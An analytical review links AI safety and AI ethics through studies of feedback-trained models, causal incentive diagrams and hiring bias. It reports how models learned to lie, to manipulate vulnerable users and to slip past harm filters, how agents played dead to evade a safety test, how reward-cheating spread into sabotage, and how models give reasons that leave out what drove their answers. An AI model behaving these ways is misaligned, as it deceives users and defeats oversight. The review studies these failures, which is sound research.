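In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when user ratings are the main training signal. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Each round of training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the updated model then talked to more simulated users. Companies train recommenders in a similar loop.

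The experiment had four settings. The last column matches each to the ways a recommender can harm users.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned | Similar recommender failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish | Exploits a weakness |
| Booking a ticket | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success or steer the user away from booking | Causes a false belief |
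| Advice on trying something harmful | The user tried it and had a good experience | To leave out the drawbacks | Changes the user in a way that improves later ratings |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | Exploits a weakness |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and increased with further training. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

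In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Invented numbers show why such targeting pays. Suppose an honest reply gets a good rating from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, while an indulgent reply gets one from 10% and 90%. The share of good ratings is then

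honest with everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 78.8%
indulgent with everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 11.6%
indulgent only with vulnerable users: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 80.2%.

Targeting raises the average by only 1.4 percentage points, which a company could easily mistake for ordinary improvement. An indulgent reply adds 70 points with a vulnerable user and subtracts 70 with anyone else, so it raises the average only if the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. A model that knows more about its users can find more people who meet that condition. This may be why OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

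Standard tests didn't reliably detect the problem. Sycophancy and toxicity scores often stayed the same even when all users were vulnerable. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the test scores but reduced the harm only a little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the filter stopped the lies about successful bookings, and the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A judge would find that question harder to identify as harmful because it isn't a lie.

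The main limitation is that no real people took part. The researchers' instructions determined what the simulated users rewarded, and the researchers describe the advice setting as unrealistic. In the main test of targeting, background information hinted that the vulnerable users were gullible, although the result held without those hints. Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that only a few real users would need to behave this way. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so 2% would have been 10 million people.

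### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience instead of individual ratings. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each text, and training favoured the version most of them preferred. In the method shown here, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another model then checked for harmful content.

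| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

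Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. El and Zou report 188.6% more disinformation from Qwen, a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. With one post for each of the 1,024 test articles, that would be about 49 false posts instead of 17, too large a difference to put down to chance. Qwen's misleading sales pitches would rise from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

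Llama's posts are an exception. After training, they beat the original model's posts in 52.4% of comparisons but contained less disinformation. Training on an audience's preferences therefore doesn't always favour falsehood. The effect presumably depends on whether the audience prefers false versions and on which texts the model happens to generate during training.

El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is good evidence that what the model learned from simulated customers also works on real ones, but it doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them.

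### What recommenders and approval-seeking chatbots share

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe a structure shared by recommenders trained on likes and language models trained on human ratings. A person has to see the system's output before reacting to it, so the output can influence the reaction. Training rewards outputs that get good reactions, even if they only influenced the person and weren't useful. They add that it is unclear whether current systems are manipulative.

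| Part | Recommender | Approval-seeking chatbot | Strategic deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Clicks, replies and time spent | Ratings | Any signal, even an accurate one |
| How the system affects the signal | Chooses posts | Writes replies | Behaves so that overseers judge it well |
| What it must learn about people | Which posts get reactions | Which replies get good ratings | What its overseers believe and how they would respond |
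| Goal beyond the signal | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

The first two systems correspond closely, and simulations suggest that similar conditions make both failures worse. Williams and colleagues' model behaved well with users who didn't reward harmful replies. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender mostly showed centrist users what they already liked, because it couldn't polarize them. Both systems learned to exploit only the users whose reactions rewarded it.

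Planning ahead made the problem worse in simulated recommenders, but the evidence for chatbots is less clear. When Williams and colleagues trained chatbots over conversations of up to ten steps, harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result doesn't settle whether planning ahead has the same effect in chatbots.

Training on a signal that the system can't influence as easily should help with both failures. For chatbots, that signal could come from paid raters. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. A recommender could similarly be trained on feedback from people outside its audience, although they may not know what its users enjoy. Ward and colleagues propose training either kind of system on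 the feedback that people would have given if the system had not influenced their preferences. This requires a good model of how people change, which is hard to build.

The evidence for such remedies is incomplete. In simulations, penalizing changes in users' preferences made a recommender's choices much better by the users' original standards. For chatbots, OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update changed too many things at once to be a clean test. Williams and colleagues' comparison between users is close to one, because the same model, trained in a single process, was harmful only with users whose feedback rewarded it.

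Approval-seeking deception and manipulative recommendation therefore share a mechanism in the sense that the same changes to the training signal affect both. Other remedies work on only one of them. For example, showing users the error message from a failed booking would expose the chatbot's lie, but there is no comparable error to reveal when a recommender makes people angry with true stories.

### Where strategic deception differs

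Suppose a developer replaced its raters with ones who noticed every falsehood and never gave in to flattery. An approval-seeking chatbot would no longer gain anything by lying, and further training would make its lies less common. A strategic deceiver could pass the same training by behaving well for as long as that served its goal. Its good behaviour would earn high ratings, so training would do little to change the goal. Both kinds of deception mislead people, but their mechanisms differ, so improving the training signal removes the cause of approval-seeking deception but not necessarily of strategic deception.

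Strategic deception is closer to goal misgeneralization, since both can arise from a correct training signal. But the CoinRun program did nothing to hide its unintended goal, which became obvious once the coin moved.

Strategic deception is also hard to identify from behaviour alone. Park and colleagues describe CICERO, a program Meta built to play the strategy game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to attack England and then promised to defend England. That took planning and some model of what the other player would believe, but CICERO was pursuing the victory it had been built to seek. In another of their examples, AI agents played dead in a safety test designed to remove variants that copied themselves quickly. The agents that happened to play dead survived, so selection could have produced what looks like a plot against the overseer even if the agents had no model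 of the overseer.

### Whether one grows into the other

Some researchers would reject a sharp line between approval-seeking and strategic deception. Another survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), holds that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably engage in deceptive behaviors" when outside conditions trigger them. One could argue that approval-seeking develops into strategic deception as systems become more capable. Training on approval rewards whatever wins approval. A more capable system can win more of it by predicting what its raters know and believe, so it develops a model of its overseers. If approval then becomes a goal in itself, the system has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change that goal, which gives it everything strategic deception requires.

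There is some evidence for the early steps. Larger models repeat users' opinions more often. Filtering pushed Williams and colleagues' model toward subtler manipulation, and when they let the model write out its reasoning, that reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate users. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, a model that cheated on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research, which suggests that exploiting a faulty signal can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere.

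The evidence for the last step is much weaker. Williams and colleagues report that when Denison and colleagues tried in 2024 to lead models from sycophancy to tampering with their own rewards, the models tampered very rarely, even with a carefully designed series of tasks. In Williams and colleagues' own experiment, the models' written reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive. This looks more like rationalization than a hidden plan, though written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers. In Anthropic's experiment, the spread of misbehaviour depended on how training presented the cheating, so it was not an automatic result of capability.

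*From Hallucination to Scheming* cites a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues, which found that leading models did not yet show worrying levels of stealth or situational awareness but were improving quickly. This offers little reassurance about the much more capable models of late 2026. It suggests that earlier models rarely engaged in strategic deception partly because they lacked the ability, and that this limitation is disappearing.

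"Inevitably" is still too strong. Llama had an incentive to win its audience and did so with less disinformation, so an incentive to please people doesn't always produce even simple falsehoods. Greater capability probably makes it easier for a system to deceive strategically if it has a goal to protect, but it doesn't explain where that goal would come from. A direct test would train models of increasing capability on ratings from gullible users, then replace those users with accurate raters. If the more capable models stopped lying only while the accurate raters were watching, that would be strong evidence that approval-seeking had developed into strategic deception.

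## One formal model for unfair decisions and user manipulation

A recommender or chatbot gains by changing its users only if the change affects the signal that training rewards. Whether it does is a question about cause and effect, and so is whether someone's race affects a decision about them. *Agent Incentives* (2021) analyses both questions with causal influence diagrams. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, works through one example from AI ethics and one from AI safety.

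### How the diagrams work

A causal influence diagram consists of points, called nodes, and arrows that run from causes to effects. A decision node represents what the system chooses, and a utility node represents the score it tries to maximize. Chance nodes represent everything else, such as facts about a person. An arrow from any node to a decision node means the system observes the first node's value before it decides.

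In Carey and colleagues' fairness example, a program predicts how likely drivers are to have an accident. It knows only their address and marital status. Race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents get recorded but not how many happen. In slightly simplified form, the arrows are:

- race → address → predicted risk → accuracy
- address → recorded accidents → accuracy
- age → recorded accidents
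- marital status → predicted risk

The predicted risk is the decision node, accuracy is the utility node, and the rest are chance nodes.

A full model adds an equation for each chance and utility node that calculates the node's value from its direct causes and random noise. An analyst can then set one variable to a new value and recalculate everything downstream. Many sets of equations fit the same arrows, so an analyst can tell only what is possible from the arrows alone.

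### Response incentives and counterfactual fairness

There is a response incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, some change to X would change the decision. According to Carey and colleagues, a diagram with one decision allows a response incentive on X if and only if

1. a path of arrows leads from X to something the system observes, W (which may be X itself),
2. a path of arrows leads from the decision to the utility, and
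3. W carries information about the utility that the decision and the system's other observations don't already provide.

"Allows" means that the incentive exists under at least one set of equations that fits the diagram. If any of the three conditions fails, the incentive doesn't exist under any such set.

Race meets all three conditions because it affects address, and address helps predict recorded accidents. Age fails the first condition because it affects nothing the program observes, and marital status fails the third because it does not help predict accidents.

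Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group, with everything that follows from that, such as a different address. Formally, a policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute if

Pr(D(a′) = d | o, a) = Pr(D = d | o, a)

for every possible decision d. Here o is what the system observed about a person, a is the person's actual attribute, and D(a′) is the decision they would have received with attribute a′.

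Carey and colleagues prove that a counterfactually fair optimal policy exists if and only if there is no response incentive on the attribute. If there is a response incentive on race, every optimal policy is unfair in this sense, so training the program better won't help. If there isn't one, at least one optimal policy is fair, but others may not be.

Some critics find counterfactual fairness too strict, because it might be reasonable for the program to use address. Carey and colleagues therefore mention a combined test, which finds an incentive for unfairness only if knowing the person's race would also improve the program's performance. The program passes this test because address already contains all the information that race could provide about recorded accidents.

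That result seems too lenient. Address predicts which accidents get recorded, not which ones happen, so a driver from a neighbourhood with thorough records looks riskier than an equally careful driver from elsewhere. The combined test misses this because it takes the utility node as given, and here that node measures accuracy against a faulty label. The healthcare algorithm's cost label had a similar fault. If the program were scored on actual accidents, address would no longer help it and the response incentive on race would disappear, but the company would need to know about accidents that nobody recorded.

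### Unfair predictions from fair labels

A better label can't help when the label is already fair. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, use the same kind of diagram to study unfairness that training itself introduces. They measure it as

|gap between groups in predictions| − |gap between groups in labels|,

where a gap is the difference between two groups' averages. A positive result means that the model has made the gap larger.

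In one of their examples, 80% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants have degrees in maths, and the rest have degrees in statistics. On a hiring test, 51% of mathematicians and 49% of statisticians pass, so men's pass rate is only 1.2 percentage points higher than women's. A model that predicts probabilities reproduces that gap. But if training counts each prediction as either right or wrong, the model scores best by predicting that every mathematician passes and every statistician fails. The predicted gap is then 60 percentage points, 58.8 of which come from training.

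Predicting probabilities isn't always enough. In another example, a model uses the result of an earlier test to predict who will pass the final test of a music course. Men and women are equally talented and equally likely to pass the final test. But the earlier test is biased, because all talented men pass it and only 90% of talented women do. The table shows the best possible predictions of a person's chance of passing the final test.

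| | Gender hidden from the model | Gender known to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Man who failed the earlier test | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| Man who passed it | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| Woman who failed it | 9.5% | 13.6% |
| Woman who passed it | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Average for men | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Average for women | 48.0% | 50.0% |

Without gender, the model can't treat a woman's failure on the earlier test as weaker evidence than a man's. Ashurst and colleagues prove that adding the protected attribute as an input always removes the incentive to introduce a gap, provided that training makes the average outcome the best prediction. In this example, adding gender slightly disadvantages women who passed the earlier test, which they might reasonably consider unfair. The gap returns if the school turns the predictions into yes-or-no decisions with a cut-off at 50%, because then everyone who passed the earlier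 test gets a yes and everyone who failed gets a no.

Hiding gender can also shift prejudice onto something that looks neutral. Suppose reviewers value mathematics and statistics degrees at 5 points each, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. If 80% of mathematicians are men and 80% of statisticians are women, a model that sees only the degree and copies the reviewers' scores would give mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, so the overall measure improves. But the model now penalizes statisticians, including men, for a degree the reviewers considered equally good.

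The music example differs from the usual kinds of biased training data. The labels are correct, neither group is too small, the cases in deployment can be exactly like those in training, and more data of the same kind would change nothing. It isn't goal misgeneralization either, since the model does as well on its objective as its inputs allow.

### Control incentives and the redesigned recommender

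Unlike response incentives, which concern what affects a decision, instrumental control incentives concern the decision's effects. A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can gain utility by influencing X. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this definition in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining that the system makes its decision twice. One copy of the decision affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if changing the first copy would change the system's utility.

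More exactly, for every optimal policy there must be a situation o that can occur and an alternative decision d such that

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o],

where U is the utility and U(X_d) is what it would be if X took the value it has under d while everything else followed the original decision. A diagram with one decision allows this incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to the utility.

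For a recommender that maximizes clicks, the relevant arrows are:

- original opinions → posts shown → clicks
- posts shown → influenced opinions → clicks

Influenced opinions lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so the recommender may increase its utility by changing them. A designer can do little about the arrow from posts to opinions, since what people read affects what they think. Carey and colleagues instead propose removing the arrow from influenced opinions to the utility. The redesigned recommender's reward depends on the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than on the user's actual clicks.

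To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a user sees up to five suggested posts and leaves after the first one they don't click on. They click on a cooking post 60% of the time. They click on a first conspiracy post only 40% of the time, but reading one raises their chance of clicking on the next to 90%.

| Feed | Average clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
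| Five cooking posts | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Five conspiracy posts | 1.64 | 0.66 |

A recommender that maximizes actual clicks over the whole sequence would choose the conspiracy feed, and the redesigned recommender would choose the cooking feed. Carroll and colleagues describe such methods as hiding an incentive, because the system optimizes with a deliberately inaccurate model in which its posts don't change the user.

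The redesign works only if the click predictions leave out the effect of changed opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest a model that treats posts as independent of one another, or one trained on data from users who each saw a single post. Either would predict clicks less accurately on a platform whose users read many related posts.

### Influence without an incentive

Now suppose the user already likes conspiracy posts and clicks on the first one 70% of the time. The redesigned recommender would choose conspiracy posts because it predicts 1.94 clicks from them, compared with 1.38 from cooking posts. Reading the conspiracy posts would still strengthen the user's interest, so the recommender would change the user's opinions as a side effect, even though it has no incentive to do so.

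In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize the redesign by training a system only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through a "delicate" variable, such as a user's preferences. In their simplest test, a person blocks the short way to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10 points, while the redesigned agent takes the long way round and earns 1. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the redesigned agent takes the short way, because it is indifferent to where the person is.

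That indifference makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to be harmed by side effects. They tested this in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where users become more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive slowed the change in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random shifted preferences somewhat, and accurate recommenders shifted them faster because they showed each user the same topic more often.

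Farquhar and colleagues connect this to Armstrong and Gorman's objection that a system with no incentive to influence a variable may still do so systematically if the variable carries information about the utility. Suppose a mobile game chooses each new player's first opponent and earns money when players buy weapons. It sells a sword and a more expensive axe that is equally good. Players who lose to a strong opponent with an axe start to overrate axes, but they also learn how to fight with one.

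To remove the incentive to mislead players, the company could make the program predict purchases from players' original opinions of the weapons. This requires predicting what players would buy if they had learned to use an axe but didn't overrate it. The data contain no such players, because overrating axes and knowing how to use them always go together. The program therefore can't learn from the data which of the two leads people to buy axes. If it attributes the purchases to skill, it will still predict that opponents with axes sell more axes, and will keep choosing them. As in shortcut learning, two rules fit the same data, and training may not find the one the company needs.

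Carey and colleagues had already warned that removing an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy for it. The later name "instrumental control incentive" makes clearer that the concept covers only influence that serves as a means to an end. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds the impact incentive, which also covers side effects.

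### Optimal systems and known causes

The definitions describe optimal policies, but trained systems are often far from optimal. In Krueger and colleagues' simulations, for example, weak recommenders didn't learn to exploit their influence on users' interests. A system could therefore be unable to act on an incentive that the diagram correctly identifies. It could also do harm by mistake, without an incentive.

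A decision problem may also have more than one optimal policy. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes a recommender whose user watches anything that either matches their preference or is addictive. Showing what the user likes and showing addictive content both earn the maximum watch time, so both are optimal, and the diagram doesn't show which one training would produce. The addictive policy doesn't depend on changing the user's preferences, so checking for an incentive to change them would miss the problem.

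The results also depend on which arrows the analyst draws. Ashurst and colleagues note that an analyst can use expert knowledge to diagram a system that hasn't been built yet or that a company keeps secret, but a missing arrow can hide an incentive. For example, a diagram of one round would show no incentive for Krueger and colleagues' short-sighted programs to influence later rounds. The diagram would have to include the selection among programs to reveal the incentive that population-based training created.

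Even when a diagram's arrows are correct, the criteria can rule out an incentive but can't confirm one or measure its size. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random models whose diagrams allowed training to introduce a gap between groups. When training counted predictions as either right or wrong, the gap grew by more than 0.01 in only 20% of the models. Confirming an incentive requires data. For methods like Farquhar and colleagues', even experiments aren't enough once effects extend over several steps, because isolating the part that passes through a user's preferences requires further assumptions.

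### What a common language can establish

Writing two failures in the same notation does not show that they share a mechanism. A chess program has an instrumental control incentive on its opponent's queen, because capturing it helps the program win. This incentive has the same formal type as a recommender's incentive to change opinions, but nobody needs to remove it from the chess program. The notation fits almost any decision with known causes, so a failure's fit is very weak evidence about what kind of failure it is.

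The diagrams are more useful for comparing particular remedies. Scoring the accident program on actual accidents and scoring the recommender on clicks predicted from the user's original opinions are the same kind of change. Both stop an unwanted variable from affecting the utility and remove the incentive in question. The two examples therefore share a mechanism for this remedy, at least under the toy models' assumptions.

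The healthcare algorithm complicates the comparison, because removing every response incentive on race would be the wrong aim there. Predicting illness instead of cost was a clear improvement, but it would not make the algorithm counterfactually fair if race affects people's health, for instance through their living conditions. An optimal predictor of illness would still respond to race through patients' diagnoses, and by doing so it would give more places to the people who need them.

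Other remedies work for only one of the two problems, because the unwanted path leads into the accident program's decision but out of the recommender's. Removing a system's influence on people wouldn't fix the accident program, since its predictions don't change where anyone lives. Giving a model more information about the people it assesses can close the gap in the music example, but could help a recommender or chatbot find the users who are easiest to influence.

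A response incentive can be undesirable in AI ethics but desirable in AI safety. Everitt and colleagues point out that a hiring system generally shouldn't respond to a person's gender, but an AI system should respond to an instruction to switch off. A method that removed all response incentives would make the hiring system fairer but the other system harder to stop.

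## What AI ethics would gain from AI safety

A causal diagram can show that a hiring system might respond to an applicant's race, but not whether a trained model actually does. AI safety researchers have worked on similar questions to find hidden faults before a model does harm. AI ethics could gain from their tools for looking inside models, their tests of whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its output, and their studies of how failures change as systems become more capable. Researchers have already tried all three approaches in studying discrimination.

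### Correcting a hiring model from the inside

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models which applicants for IT jobs to interview. Each résumé appeared in several versions that differed only in the name and pronouns, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

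In a simple setup like those of earlier studies, the warnings worked. In four open-weight models, which anyone can download, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. Despite the same warnings, all four models became biased, and the gap in Mistral Small reached 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

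The models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the diversity-related phrases from Meta's text. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the open-weight models' internal processing. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and used the difference between the averages as a "race direction". They found a gender direction in the same way. If v is an activation, u is the direction (scaled to length 1) and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it, the correction replaces v with

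v − (v · u − b)u.

If Black candidates average 3 along the race direction and White candidates average 1, the correction sets every candidate's value to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

This reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all of them. Although the researchers had found the race direction with a separate set of invented scenarios, the method also worked on anonymous résumés that listed an alumni group from a historically Black college, a clue that deleting names would not have removed.

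The table shows the side effects. The exam is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Candidates accepted, before | Candidates accepted, after | Exam score, before | Exam score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 69.5% |

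Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the removal of bias. That probably doesn't explain all of the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate. Closing an 11-point racial gap only by accepting more White candidates would raise the average by 5.5 points, and closing an equal gender gap the same way would add another 5.5. The correction seems to have made this model more lenient with everyone, which an employer would need to know.

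The basic idea is already familiar in AI ethics. Early work on erasing concepts from models aimed to remove attributes such as gender, and other researchers later used similar methods to make language models more honest or to stop them from refusing requests. Ethics researchers would gain a version that works on modern language models.

The correction helps when a model reacts to race itself. It would not have fixed the healthcare algorithm, which needed a better label.

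### Testing a model's stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that this reasoning is not a reliable account of how models decide, so an auditor can't count on finding discrimination by reading it. Models in their study gave answers that fitted social stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the stereotypes.

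*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler influence that Turpin and colleagues also tested. They ordered the options in multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

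Later models still leave influences out of their explanations. In an experiment cited by Barez and colleagues, Chen and colleagues gave models prompts that contained a suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers caution that such tests can overstate the problem. An explanation can omit some details and still be useful, but the omission matters a great deal if the missing reason is the applicant's race.

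Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the name and pronouns had changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams" on the stated grounds that her long government experience was transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government.

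Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such cases. One language model reads a few applications and suggests features that might affect decisions. It then helps produce two versions of many applications, one with the feature and one without, and the model under test decides on both. A feature counts as an unstated bias if

1. it changes decisions in one direction significantly more often than in the other, and
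2. the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They found unstated preferences for women and for minority applicants, mostly of 2 to 6 percentage points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often if the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where it made a difference. The method also detected biases that nobody had specified in advance, such as a preference for loan applications written in a formal tone.

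To check the method, the researchers gave a model secret instructions to favour or reject certain applicants, and the method detected 85% of these biases. It can't find a bias if the first model doesn't propose the relevant feature. Some unstated factors are also fair, so someone still has to judge whether, say, fluency in Spanish is relevant to a job.

Half of this method comes from economists, who have long measured discrimination by sending employers matching applications under different names. The new part is comparing the results with the reasons the decision-maker gives. Ethics researchers have good reason to want this comparison, because a rejected applicant who appeals on the basis of a misleading explanation will be arguing about the wrong thing. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and estimate that 21.7% relied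 on chain of thought to show how a model works. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

### Whether more capable models are less biased

AI safety researchers routinely ask whether a failure will shrink or grow as models improve. Selecting more strongly for a faulty proxy, for example, can make the harm worse. For social bias, the answer depends on what researchers measure.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) compared four generations of OpenAI models in two ways. It first asked the models directly which group a person probably belonged to, given something the person had done. It then had them play people of different genders, races or political views who faced a choice, such as whether to evacuate before a flood. The gap between groups is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's, averaged over 12 cases, with a maximum of 1.

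| Model | Significant gaps, direct questions | Average gap | Significant gaps, simulated choices | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 of 12 | 0.81 | 2 of 12 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 of 12 | 0.74 | 10 of 12 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 of 12 | 0.00 | 9 of 12 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 12 | 0.08 | 11 of 12 | 0.55 |

Li and colleagues conclude that bias in simulated choices increased as models advanced. But the average gap didn't grow after GPT-3.5-turbo, and GPT-3 scored low because it made nearly the same choice whoever it was playing. The study also measures stereotyped choices in role-play, which aren't quite discrimination. Nobody loses a job when a model playing a conservative would rather be a plumber than an astronaut, but someone could if a model relied on such stereotypes when acting for a real person.

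Hiring audits provide more direct evidence. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points, and four had no clear gap, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026.

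This suggests real progress against the older bias, but not that capability caused it. Gao and colleagues think the change came from training meant to align models with human values, but they didn't test this. They also used short prompts that required one-word answers, and Karvonen and Marks found that models that look fair in simple setups can become biased in realistic ones.

A model can also favour a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times as likely to hire women as otherwise identical men, but recommended paying the women less, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar a man would get.

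*Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) used a test in which "unknown" is the right answer to some questions. The largest Qwen3 model tested answered 89% correctly and the smallest 49%, but the rate of biased answers followed no simple trend with size. The study also compressed the models to save memory. In 26 cases the compressed version gave fewer biased answers than the original, but in 20 of those it also answered "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. A model can therefore get a lower bias score by answering less, without treating people more fairly.

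*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) measured the correlation between model size and bias on five tests, separately for gender, race and religion. Larger models were significantly more biased in 9 of the 15 combinations when the tests compared groups directly, but in only one when the tests presented each group on its own.

Longer reasoning does not dependably reduce bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it greatly reduced stereotyped associations in GPT and Claude models, but made no significant difference in Gemini and Llama models. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) found that the effect of reasoning on gender bias was superficial and unreliable.

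Systems that act on their own can also develop biases that were not in their training data. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models assign tasks to members of invented groups that did not differ in ability. The models still came to sort the groups into different tasks, and did so less fairly than human participants. Newer and larger models did this more. The likely cause is a trade-off between trying new options and repeating what has worked. For example, an agent that gives a job to someone from group A and sees it done well may keep choosing people from group A and never learn that group B would do just as well. Better training data alone wouldn't prevent this, and researchers would miss it if they only checked a model before it started work.

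Evidence from more realistic agents is thin. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) studied hiring, lending and medical triage and found only a small effect in hiring, where names that suggested White men got the lowest scores. Each "agent" made its decision in a single step, so the study can't show what happens over a long task. An early draft mistakenly reported a substantial disparity because it compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same model. By chance alone, the spread across six groups is about 2.25 times as large as the difference between two runs.

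In these studies, more capable models were not reliably less biased. The hiring audits did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so their results may not apply to those models. For AI ethics, the main gain from studying how capability affects bias is a reason to repeat audits whenever a company replaces a model or lets it do more without supervision.

### Who can use the tools

Ethics researchers often study systems they don't control, where tools that work on a model's internals are of little use. This seriously limits the first gain. Karvonen and Marks showed the bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but could correct it only in open-weight models. An employer that runs an open-weight model could apply the correction, but a rejected applicant could not check whether the employer had done so.

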